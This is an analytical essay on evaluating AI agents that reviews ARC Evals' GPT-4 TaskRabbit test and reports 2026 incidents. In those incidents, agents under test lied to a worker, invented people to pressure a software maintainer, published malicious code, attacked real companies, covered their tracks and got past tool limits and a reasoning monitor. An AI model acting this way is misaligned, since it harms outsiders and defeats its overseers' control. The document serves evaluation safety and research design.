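A client that wants to widen a penetration test can add another of its own servers to the scope, or ask another owner for permission to include theirs. Each added system is named, and its owner can refuse. But an evaluator who connects an AI agent to the open internet adds millions of systems at once, and no one can consent on behalf of all their owners.

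Human testers can stop and make a phone call when they aren't sure whether an action is in scope. An agent may take dozens more steps before anyone reads its log, so evaluators need either software that blocks actions outside the scope or a person who approves each action.

The rules of engagement are still useful to AI evaluators, because evaluators are people and can sign them. Evaluators can enter the list of authorised targets as a setting in the network software. An evaluator who is thinking of opening the network is in much the same position as a penetration tester tempted to follow a lead outside the agreed scope, so the requirement to get permission before deviating can apply to both.

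### How ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals, which later became METR, was one of the first teams to test whether language models could act dangerously on their own, and it had much looser rules. It tested whether early versions of GPT-4 and Claude could replicate autonomously, for example by making money, paying for a server and copying themselves onto it.

Barnes, who led the team testing GPT-4, described its method in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview published in June 2023. The team gave the model a task, such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of itself, and watched how it failed. They then considered whether it might have succeeded under slightly different circumstances, perhaps with different tools. "And then we try to give it those tools and iterate from there," Barnes said. Adding tools during testing was therefore part of the team's normal method.

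The researchers also sometimes picked the most promising of several options the model had generated. Other times they corrected a particular kind of mistake, such as an invented fact, to see whether the model would then succeed or had a more basic problem with its reasoning. They couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), so they corrected by hand the faults they thought fine-tuning would remove.

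Barnes explained this as a way to build in a margin of error. If a model can't replicate itself even after people have fixed every small thing that goes wrong, the conclusion that it is safe doesn't depend on a fault that somebody might soon fix. This argument is sound when the model fails, but when it succeeds, evaluators have to work out how much their help contributed.

### What happened with the TaskRabbit worker

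The best-known result of these tests is one such success. OpenAI included a short excerpt in the system card, the technical document it published with GPT-4, and the story spread quickly. Vice reported that GPT-4 had hired an unwitting worker through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. In the popular version, the model met a CAPTCHA (a puzzle used to keep automated programs off websites), thought of paying a human to solve it, and lied about being a robot to get the worker's help.

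ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* reproduces much of the log, and it shows that the model did less by itself than this suggests.

| Part of the episode | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The idea of hiring a person | The researchers' prompt |
| A TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 | The researchers' prompt |
| The job description, the $20 offer, the choice of worker and the messages | The model |
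| Typing, clicking and taking screenshots | A researcher, following the model's commands |
| The idea of asking the same worker to solve a later CAPTCHA | A researcher's hint |
| The decision to hide that it was a robot, and the excuse | The model |

According to the prompt, the model couldn't solve CAPTCHAs because it couldn't process images or audio. It was trying to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee, but opening an account there also required solving one. Its task was to hire a human to open the account. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described each page in text. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was unclear.

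The worker opened the account within minutes. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and decided to delegate it to another copy of itself, which presumably couldn't have seen the image either. The researcher then replaced the model's reasoning with two sentences saying that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but its worker could. The model went back to the worker, asked for help and sent a screenshot.

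The worker solved that CAPTCHA, but the site produced a second one. The worker then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the model was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second CAPTCHA too, but the puzzle had timed out by the time the model submitted the answer. The researcher didn't want to press the worker further and ended the run, so the model never got into the account.

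As the popular version says, GPT-4 lied to the worker without being told to, and it wrote the excuse without help. But the researchers had already given it a false human name to use and told it that it couldn't process images, which is close to the excuse it gave. The log is good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie when a person questioned it, but poor evidence that it could have found a human helper on its own.

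The model received the hint during the study, whereas the TaskRabbit account, the card and the researcher's help with browsing were in place from the start. ARC Evals allowed people to help an agent that was stuck for reasons that seemed relatively trivial, but this particular help was not specified in advance. The hint added only two sentences of context and no new tool or connection, but it led the model to go back to a member of the public and ask for more than the original job. The model told the lie in that conversation.

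ARC Evals helped the model to explore abilities just beyond the reach of the models of the time. That was a good reason for having a researcher act as the browser. Barnes conceded that this was in some sense a substantive intervention, but the team was confident that models would soon be able to browse, and by the time of the interview GPT-4 could do so through plug-ins. The hint stood in for a model that would remember it had already hired someone who could see. It is harder to defend on the same grounds, because the team could not point to a comparable product on the way.

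### Was the test itself safe?

ARC Evals set stricter rules for a later set of tests. Researchers supervised every run and had instructions to stop if the agent was about to interact with a person who hadn't consented, or to do anything unethical or illegal. To study phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password, the team had a researcher play the victim. A person approved every action the agent took while browsing the web, though researchers sometimes let it take several routine steps elsewhere without checking each one. The team also stopped helping agents that were stuck, and intervened only to get past refusals.

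These guidelines didn't apply to the TaskRabbit run, which was a separate experiment. If they had, the researcher would have had to stop before the model contacted the worker, or play the worker's part. If the researcher had played the worker, the team might still have seen the lie, since the model would have faced the same question.

ARC Evals also considered whether an agent could get around its supervisors by taking actions that looked harmless but weren't. It concluded from its tests that the agents weren't capable enough, but expected that this might change. This was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it made the safety of the test depend on the model being weak, which is what the test was meant to measure. The argument becomes less reliable as models become more capable and evaluation becomes more important. After the escapes and attacks of 2026, evaluators can't assume that a new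 model is too weak to cause trouble.

Barnes also said that the team would worry less about its experiments if they weren't that dangerous compared with what other people were already doing with the models. This argument has some merit when a developer is about to release a model to the public, because a supervised test then adds little to the total risk. It works less well for tests that give a model abilities or access that ordinary users wouldn't give it. Barnes acknowledged that the team might sometimes be the main people training models to behave badly, and said it would then look for harmless behaviour that resembled the dangerous kind. The comparison also doesn't help individuals affected by a test, such as the TaskRabbit worker, who was no better off because other people were using GPT-4 carelessly.

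Publishing the work also carried a risk. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early program that let GPT-4 carry out tasks step by step, told ARC Evals that the system card's description of its tests had helped inspire the program. ARC Evals thought someone would probably have built such a program soon anyway, but it redacted significant parts of its later report.

The team was also setting up a safety oversight board, and researchers would have to make their case to it before running experiments. Barnes said this would reduce the risk of poor judgment "because we're excited to play with the models or whatever". An outside board is a sensible response to that risk, but one that reviews experiments beforehand wouldn't have seen the TaskRabbit hint, which a researcher wrote in the middle of a run. To catch that, the team would also have needed something like NIST's rule that testers get permission before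 they depart from the plan.

### Who decided, and who else was involved

In the TaskRabbit run, the researcher at the keyboard seems to have decided alone to give the hint. The team had a general policy of helping with trivial obstacles, and ARC Evals mentions no further approval. A penetration tester working to NIST's guide would have needed permission from whoever signed the rules of engagement. In a test at a European bank, the decision would have involved both the control team and a public official.

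ARC Evals published a very good record of the test. It printed the human-written step in a different colour from the model's own text and explained what the researcher had done, so anyone can now correct the popular version of the story. Readers of the system card's short excerpt could only guess how much help the model had received.

The good record and the informal approval made little difference to the worker, who didn't know the job was part of an experiment. The worker was lied to about a disability, but the harm was small, and they were paid, tipped and given a five-star review. Neither the team's policy nor a client's signature could have stood in for the worker's own consent. NIST expects testers to get written consent from the owner of any outside network they need to access, and the nearest equivalent here would have been to hire someone who had agreed to take part in a study.

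## What happened in 2026 when models under test had live internet access?

By 2026, agents under test were working alone for ten hours or more at a time, and some attacked real companies and tried to deceive real people over the internet. In the earlier test where GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker, a researcher was typing every command and could end the run at any point.

No public evidence suggests that any of these cases began with an evaluator giving a model more access partway through a study out of curiosity. They are still useful to an evaluator who is considering doing so, because they show what can happen when a model has live internet access that nobody has justified for that particular model.

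### The UK institute's test

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with an existing one. It ran 122 tests on seven models, using a capture-the-flag exercise in which an agent has to break into the network and retrieve hidden data. AISI left internet access open so that agents could download tools and work in conditions like a human attacker's, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It describes both choices as common practice in testing advanced models.

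Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of affected Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
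| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. It also tried to send real people messages and files that would get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

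The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because of people's vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

OpenAI (2026) reported that in GPT-5.6 Sol's one affected run, the agent used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. It also put attack code meant for the practice range on a server that the public internet could reach, though this didn't work. None of these actions was necessary for the task.

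This happened in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, but a fresh Mythos 5 agent would not necessarily behave this way at the same rate, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's use of the token also depended on what an earlier agent had left behind.

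AISI ran its agents in virtual machines isolated from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the agents had internet access and could leave things for one another on public websites, so an evaluator could no longer treat the runs as independent.

### Why AISI's agents went out of scope

The most important cause AISI lists is that it was too slow to revisit its earlier judgment that open internet access was an acceptable risk. Revisiting it sooner could have prevented the incident, whatever the agents were inclined to do.

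Internet access was the default, so each new model received it without anyone having to ask, and nothing in the routine prompted anyone to reconsider it. The original judgment may have been sensible, like the one ARC Evals made about its much weaker agents in 2023. But a judgment that depends on a model's limits should expire on a set date, or at least someone should be responsible for reviewing it when a new model arrives.

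AISI also gave its agents more access than they needed to download tools, which was one of its two reasons for providing it. A list of approved sites would cover most of those downloads. AISI says it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it probably could have used them here. Its other reason, that a human attacker would have the whole internet, does justify testing what an agent could do with wide access, but it doesn't justify letting the agent reach people who haven't agreed to take part.

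In a number of runs, an error in the prompt made the misbehaviour worse by leading the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more creative and more transgressive solutions. This can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

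The agents' rules were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI hadn't thought it clearly necessary to forbid actions like deceiving strangers, because the models had been through alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend. It relied on the agents to infer, as a penetration tester probably would have, that permission to download tools wasn't permission to trick a software maintainer.

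AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the report, gives the disabled safeguards as one example. Safeguards and isolation protect outsiders in different ways, and an evaluator who removes one is relying on the other. AISI removed the safeguards and left the network open, so only the agents' own restraint and any monitoring in place protected outsiders.

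That monitoring was not designed for the evaluation. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had submitted. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then, the agents had been active for about three days.

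### Anthropic's four incidents

At AISI, the staff had chosen to leave the connection open. At Anthropic, nobody knew there was one.

Anthropic began searching its evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July and found a fourth in August.

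All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that Anthropic uses for cybersecurity testing. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. No prompt specified which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the hidden data.

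| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database |
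| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

In at least three of these incidents, the model had already run into trouble with its task. Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the simulated target before it found the real company. The research model couldn't reach its target and looked for alternatives. The version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up but couldn't. Some of AISI's agents also believed their task had no legitimate solution.

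This should worry the evaluator in the opening scene, who is thinking of connecting an agent because it is stuck. An agent that has failed to break into the practice server has reason to look for another way to finish the task, and network access would give it many. None of the published accounts compares stuck agents with agents that were making progress, so nobody can say how much being stuck adds to the risk. But evaluators are most likely to consider granting access when an agent is stuck, which is also when several of these models attacked outsiders.

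The same error at Irregular also affected OpenAI. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. The prompt for this test, too, had ruled out internet access. Since models from two developers made much the same mistake, Claude's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the test set-up probably encouraged it.

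Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among more than 141,000. That rate isn't directly comparable with AISI's ten out of 122, because all of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have had it. Anthropic hasn't said how many of those agents were actually online or noticed that they were. The first search also missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

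Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This is good evidence that Anthropic had few serious incidents of this kind, but weak evidence of how often an agent will attack outsiders once it has a live connection and a hard task.

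### What the models believed

Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, and the prompts had given it grounds for thinking so. In its account of 30 July, Anthropic concluded that the models had sincerely and "arguably reasonably" believed this, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in that account, continued attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the research model, the newest, stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from three cases.

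On 9 September, Anthropic revised this account. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that favour continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Mythos 5 is the clearest example of biased reasoning. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the run, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible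 harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

The research model looked worse in September than it had in July. It had tested at length whether its surroundings were real and decided that it was on a complete replica of the internet. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck. Opus 4.7 looked a little better. It had recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the company was reachable and had the right name. Opus 4.7 was reckless in rarely questioning that assumption, but it was more honest with itself about where it was.

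The September account is more convincing because it doesn't depend only on what the models wrote, but it still can't establish what they believed. For example, the analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity only weakly suggested a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. Anthropic also still partly accepts the operational explanation, since it thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

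AISI's investigators came to a similar view of Mythos 5's behaviour in their own test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that the model often dismissed the software maintainer as simulated for bad reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but a human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons that the investigators identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In simulated replays, the model often attacked even though it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person.

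The two investigations aren't fully independent, because AISI and Anthropic shared their findings and were studying the same model. But Anthropic's prompts had wrongly told Claude that it was offline, whereas AISI intended its agents to use the internet. So a false statement about the connection can't explain why Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated in AISI's test.

AISI's experience also casts doubt on a remedy that Anthropic suggested in July. Anthropic thought Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt did identify the systems that agents could attack, and agents in ten runs still went beyond them. This wasn't a perfect test, because the prompt was unclear about internet use. Evaluators should state the scope, but they shouldn't open a network on the assumption that the model will respect the scope.

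Somewhat reassuringly, both organisations reported that the agents were pursuing the task they had been set, and neither found an agent with a goal of its own. But this made little difference to the people and companies affected. It also means that an evaluator can't rule out an attack just because the model has no motive beyond finishing the test.

### The October disclosure

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of cases, which were milder and more varied. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four categories:

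- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have done so
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting around limits in the tool that Claude used to fetch web pages

Some of the cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It described the real-world impact as minimal and considered the behaviour significantly less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September.

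Even so, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The suspension might seem an overreaction to a few cases with little impact, especially as some evaluations are hard to make realistic without the web. In July, Anthropic had called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk.

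The milder cases are in some ways a better argument for caution than the dramatic ones. Evaluators can tell that a hacking test with the safeguards off needs a secure network, but they are much less likely to expect trouble from a model with a tool for fetching web pages. Any model that can use a browser can submit a form, which takes no hacking skill. If evaluators can't predict which tests will lead to this sort of behaviour, it makes sense to block internet access by default and allow it only where someone can show that it is needed.

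The suspension covers only evaluations, but some of the cases came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude. It is stricter than AISI's response, which was to require a justification each time. Under either policy, a new model no longer gets live internet access just because the last one had it.

An evaluator who wants to give a stuck agent one web page mid-study might reasonably choose a fetch tool, which can only retrieve pages, and limit which pages it can retrieve. Claude got around limits of this kind. A narrow grant is still much safer than an open connection, but only if the evaluator has checked that the software enforces the limits and that the model can't get around them.

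### Who knew, and how long it took

The attacks at AISI and Anthropic had similar causes once the models were online, but the organisations discovered them very differently.

| Case | Route to access | Who knew the connection was open | How the problem came to light | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Standard setting | AISI | Security staff noticed unusual data transfers | About three days |
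| Anthropic, first three incidents | Configuration error | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Configuration error | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular | Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR | About seven months |

Evaluators who open the network deliberately, rather than by mistake, know there is traffic to watch. AISI did so deliberately but had no monitoring designed for the evaluation, though its general security monitoring caught the problem within days. Anthropic and Irregular believed that internet connections were impossible, so they had no reason to watch for them. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped to reveal the error sooner.

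Configuration errors may also be fairly common. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that a search of its recent internal evaluations had found various other errors that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. An evaluator who grants access to one website may therefore unknowingly allow access to more. Only a test of the connection will show what the agent can actually reach, because the study plan and approval form record what the evaluator meant to allow.

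Outsiders sometimes noticed what a model had done before the evaluators did. Security systems at the public registry removed Mythos 5's package about an hour after it was published, while Anthropic learned of it only from its July review. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code from AISI's test. But the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed that Claude had broken into their systems, so evaluators can't count on the targets of an attack to report it.

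Reading a model's reasoning isn't a dependable way to catch these problems either. Anthropic tested new monitors that review this reasoning after a run. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's persuasive argument that its environment was simulated misled the monitor. Anthropic had more success with monitors that can block an action as it happens.

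Noticing a problem also helps little if nobody acts on it. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff traced it to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. Two weeks later, models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company admitting that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

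An evaluator who has just opened network access out of curiosity would be badly placed to decide whether to stop the run. Unexpected behavior by the agent is the kind of result they hoped to see, and stopping would mean losing it. Someone with less stake in the outcome should have the authority to stop the run.

A short time limit on internet access would give only partial protection. The evaluator in the opening scene was considering one hour. Mythos 5 needed much longer than that to prepare its attack, so a strict one-hour limit might well have prevented it. Its package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. But closing the connection after the package was published would not have removed it from the registry or from the computers that had already installed it.

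## What does a mid-study change do to the results and to the risk estimate?

Suppose the evaluator in the opening scene connects the agent to the internet, and on the next attempt the agent breaks into the server and copies the file. One run isn't enough evidence to conclude that the agent had the skill all along and only lacked the manufacturer's page. Even if the agent also behaved well online, one run isn't enough to conclude that it is safe to leave the connection open for the remaining runs.

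### Which change made the difference

An agent that fails once may succeed the next time even if nothing has changed. If it breaks into a server in 20% of attempts, three retries will include at least one success 49% of the time. Evaluators tend to add access after a failure, so they can easily mistake luck for the effect of the new tool. To find out whether the tool helped, they also need to retry several times without it.

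Resuming a paused agent makes the effect of adding a browser harder to isolate than starting a new agent does. The resumed agent has its earlier notes and more time as well as the browser, and any of these might explain a success. A fair comparison would give a second copy of the paused agent the same extra time but no browser.

Evaluators also tend to make several changes at once. An evaluator who adds a browser will probably edit the prompt to mention it, and may raise the token budget because web pages use many tokens. If the agent then succeeds in six attempts out of ten instead of two, the evaluator can't tell whether the browser caused the improvement, because larger token budgets alone have raised scores on cyber tasks.

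Testing each change separately takes four set-ups, the original plus one for each of the three changes. That still misses combinations, such as a browser that helps only when the prompt mentions it. Covering every combination takes eight set-ups, or 80 runs at ten attempts each. AISI's longer cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, so the computing would cost about $800, much less than paying staff to read 80 transcripts.

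*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that a company hosting a model may change how it runs in ways that are difficult to detect from overall scores. If this happens when the evaluator adds the browser, the evaluator will not be able to tell the two effects apart. Running the original set-up again alongside the new one guards against this, because a hidden change would affect both.

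### Picking the best of several set-ups

Evaluators who want a model's best performance often try several set-ups and keep the one that scores highest. Even when all the set-ups are equally good, the highest score can be impressive through luck alone.

Suppose an evaluator tries five set-ups, with ten attempts at each, and the agent's true success rate is 20% in all of them. Each set-up has an 87.9% chance of producing three or fewer successes, and so about a 12% chance of producing four or more. The chance that all five produce three or fewer is 0.879⁵, or about 0.53, so there is about a 47% chance that at least one produces four or more.

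So an evaluator who tries five set-ups has nearly an even chance of finding one that seems at least twice as good as it is. On average, the best of the five gets 3.5 successes out of ten. If the evaluator reports only that set-up, the reported success rate will be about 35% for an agent whose true success rate is 20%.

Taking the best set-up is still reasonable when the question is whether the model can do something at all. A success shows that the model has the ability, however many set-ups the evaluator tried first. If the set-ups really differ, the highest scorer is also the best guess at the strongest one. A real attacker would search in much the same way. But an attacker who picked a set-up that scored highest by luck would get the true 20% from then on, so the inflated score also overstates the danger.

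The evaluator can correct for this by running the winning set-up again and reporting the new result, but ten more attempts aren't enough. A set-up with a true success rate of 20% would again score four or more 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would score below four 38% of the time. Fifty new attempts distinguish the two much better. If the evaluator decides beforehand to require at least 15 successes, the weaker set-up passes only about 6% of the time and the stronger one fails about 5% of the time.

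### When the network supplies the answer

An agent with internet access can also raise its score by looking up the answer. CAISI has documented this in cyber tests, where models found walkthroughs and answers to capture-the-flag challenges online. The International Network considers such searches a common problem that evaluators should expect, and recommends disabling internet access where it isn't essential.

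The agent in the opening scene might find several kinds of page that would help it:

- the manufacturer's page about that version of the program
- a security researcher's article on the flaw, perhaps with working attack code
- a walkthrough of this particular exercise, if its designers reused a public one
- the contents of the protected file, copied from someone else's solution

A hacker attacking a real company could use the first two, so an agent's success with them is some evidence about real attacks. The walkthrough and the copied file exist only because the server is an exercise, and an agent that relies on them has shown that it can search the web. The scoring software will record the same success in all four cases.

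This undermines the reason for granting access. The evaluator connected the agent to find out whether it had failed for lack of one fact, but a success may now mean that it found either that fact or everything it needed. The evaluator can tell which only by checking what pages the agent opened and what it did next. An unpublished exercise would be safer, but may not stay safe if agents can write to public sites. An agent in a confirming run could find something that earlier agents left behind, as happened in AISI's July test, and the run would then not be a fresh test.

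Network access also makes it harder to compare models. If last year's model took the test offline and this year's had a browser, the difference between their scores reflects both the model's improvement and the browser's effect. The evaluator also needs an offline score for the new model, even if the online one is more interesting.

### What a quiet pilot shows

Before giving an agent wider access, a cautious evaluator might test that access in a few pilot runs and continue if nothing goes wrong. AISI's July 2026 test, in which some agents targeted real people and organisations, gives a rough idea of how much such a pilot would reveal. By Anthropic's count, nine of the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions. AISI found one such run among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

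If each run carries the same risk and no run affects another, the chance that ten runs are all clean is the chance of one clean run raised to the tenth power. For a rate of 9 in 43, that is (34/43)^10, or about 10%. For 1 in 35, it is (34/35)^10, or about 75%. The table also shows how many clean runs an evaluator would need before the chance of getting them all by luck falls below 5%. The last row is for a hypothetical, safer model.

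| True rate of runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance that ten runs are all clean | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 43 | 10% | 13 |
| 1 in 35 | 75% | 104 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2,995 |

A ten-run pilot would therefore have a good chance of detecting misbehavior as frequent as Mythos 5's, but would usually miss misbehavior as frequent as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The observed rates are also uncertain. One affected run in 35 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 15%.

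The assumption that the runs are independent is doubtful here, because agents built on one another's work and some prompts contained the same error. When runs are linked in these ways, bad runs tend to cluster, and so do clean ones.

Suppose, in the extreme case, that all ten pilot runs depend on a single circumstance, such as whether an earlier agent has left a usable account online, so that either all of them go wrong or none does. At a rate of 9 in 43, the pilot would then have a 79% chance of being clean, instead of 10%. The figure for AISI's test is probably somewhere in between, but a clean pilot with connected runs is still weaker evidence than the table suggests.

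### The rule of three

The rule of three gives the highest rate of unsanctioned actions that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. After n independent runs with no such actions, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. If each run has a probability p of an unsanctioned action, then all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

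Ten clean runs give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the rate. An evaluator needs about 300 clean runs to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

The five other models in AISI's test took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 7% on their rate as a group. But they averaged only about nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5. The group clearly misbehaved less often than Mythos 5, but nine runs are too few to show that any one of the five did.

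Clean runs, however many there are, are evidence only about the conditions in which they took place. An agent with no network connection can't send malicious code to a stranger, even if it is inclined to. A thousand clean offline runs would put the rate of misbehavior below about 0.3% for offline runs, but would provide almost no evidence about how the agent would use a connection. Once the evaluator opens the network, they have a different rate to estimate and no runs yet to estimate it from.

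The same problem arises with smaller steps. Suppose the agent has had read-only access to one website for 100 runs, and the evaluator wants to let it create accounts. The earlier runs are some evidence that the agent doesn't look for ways around its limits, but they don't show what it would do with an account. Each incident could also do more harm, because the agent could use an account to deceive people, which it mostly can't do with read-only access.

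New information can also make an agent more capable during the run. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a system that barely fails the component parts of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material in its context. An agent that has caused no trouble because it didn't know how might learn how from a manual. This is a reason for caution even when the evaluator adds only documents.

Evaluators do learn something about a model's character from how it behaves under restrictions. Bad behaviour at one level of access, such as repeatedly probing the edges of a sandbox, is a strong reason not to move to the next. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence that more access is safe, partly because the model may have recognised the test. Barnett and Thiergart make this point about honeypots, which are staged situations where a model could do harm and apparently get away with it. The International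 Network notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### How quickly a judgment about access goes out of date

METR's latest figures show how soon a judgment like AISI's, that open internet access was an acceptable risk, can go stale.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models were reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

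At that pace, the length of task the best models can handle roughly triples in six months and grows tenfold in a year. An evaluator who last assessed internet access a year ago was considering agents that could handle an hour or two of work, while current ones can handle more than ten hours.

The growth rate of time horizons seems to be more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. Even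 if the doubling time were 10% longer than METR's estimate, time horizons would still grow about eightfold in a year.

These figures measure what models can do, and the chance that an agent will attack someone doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to how long it can work. They matter here because older judgments about access, such as the one ARC Evals made in 2023, relied largely on the models being weak.

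An annual review of access would be far too slow at this rate. Evaluators should also record which model each decision was about, so that readers can see if staff later reuse the decision for a different model.

### Changing a study without spoiling it

Evaluators can still change a bad set-up during a study, as long as they keep results from different conditions apart and don't use the same runs both to find an effect and to confirm it.

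The simplest step is to give each condition a version number. The International Network recommends numbering versions of an evaluation the way programmers number software. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second for smaller additions or changes, and the third for bug fixes. Correcting a prompt that cut off halfway might turn version 1.0.0 into 1.0.1. Connecting the agent to the internet would make it 2.0.0, and averaging the scores from 1.0.1 and 2.0.0 would be a mistake. The network wrote this guidance for tests simpler than agent evaluations, but says many of the practices apply to agent evaluations too.

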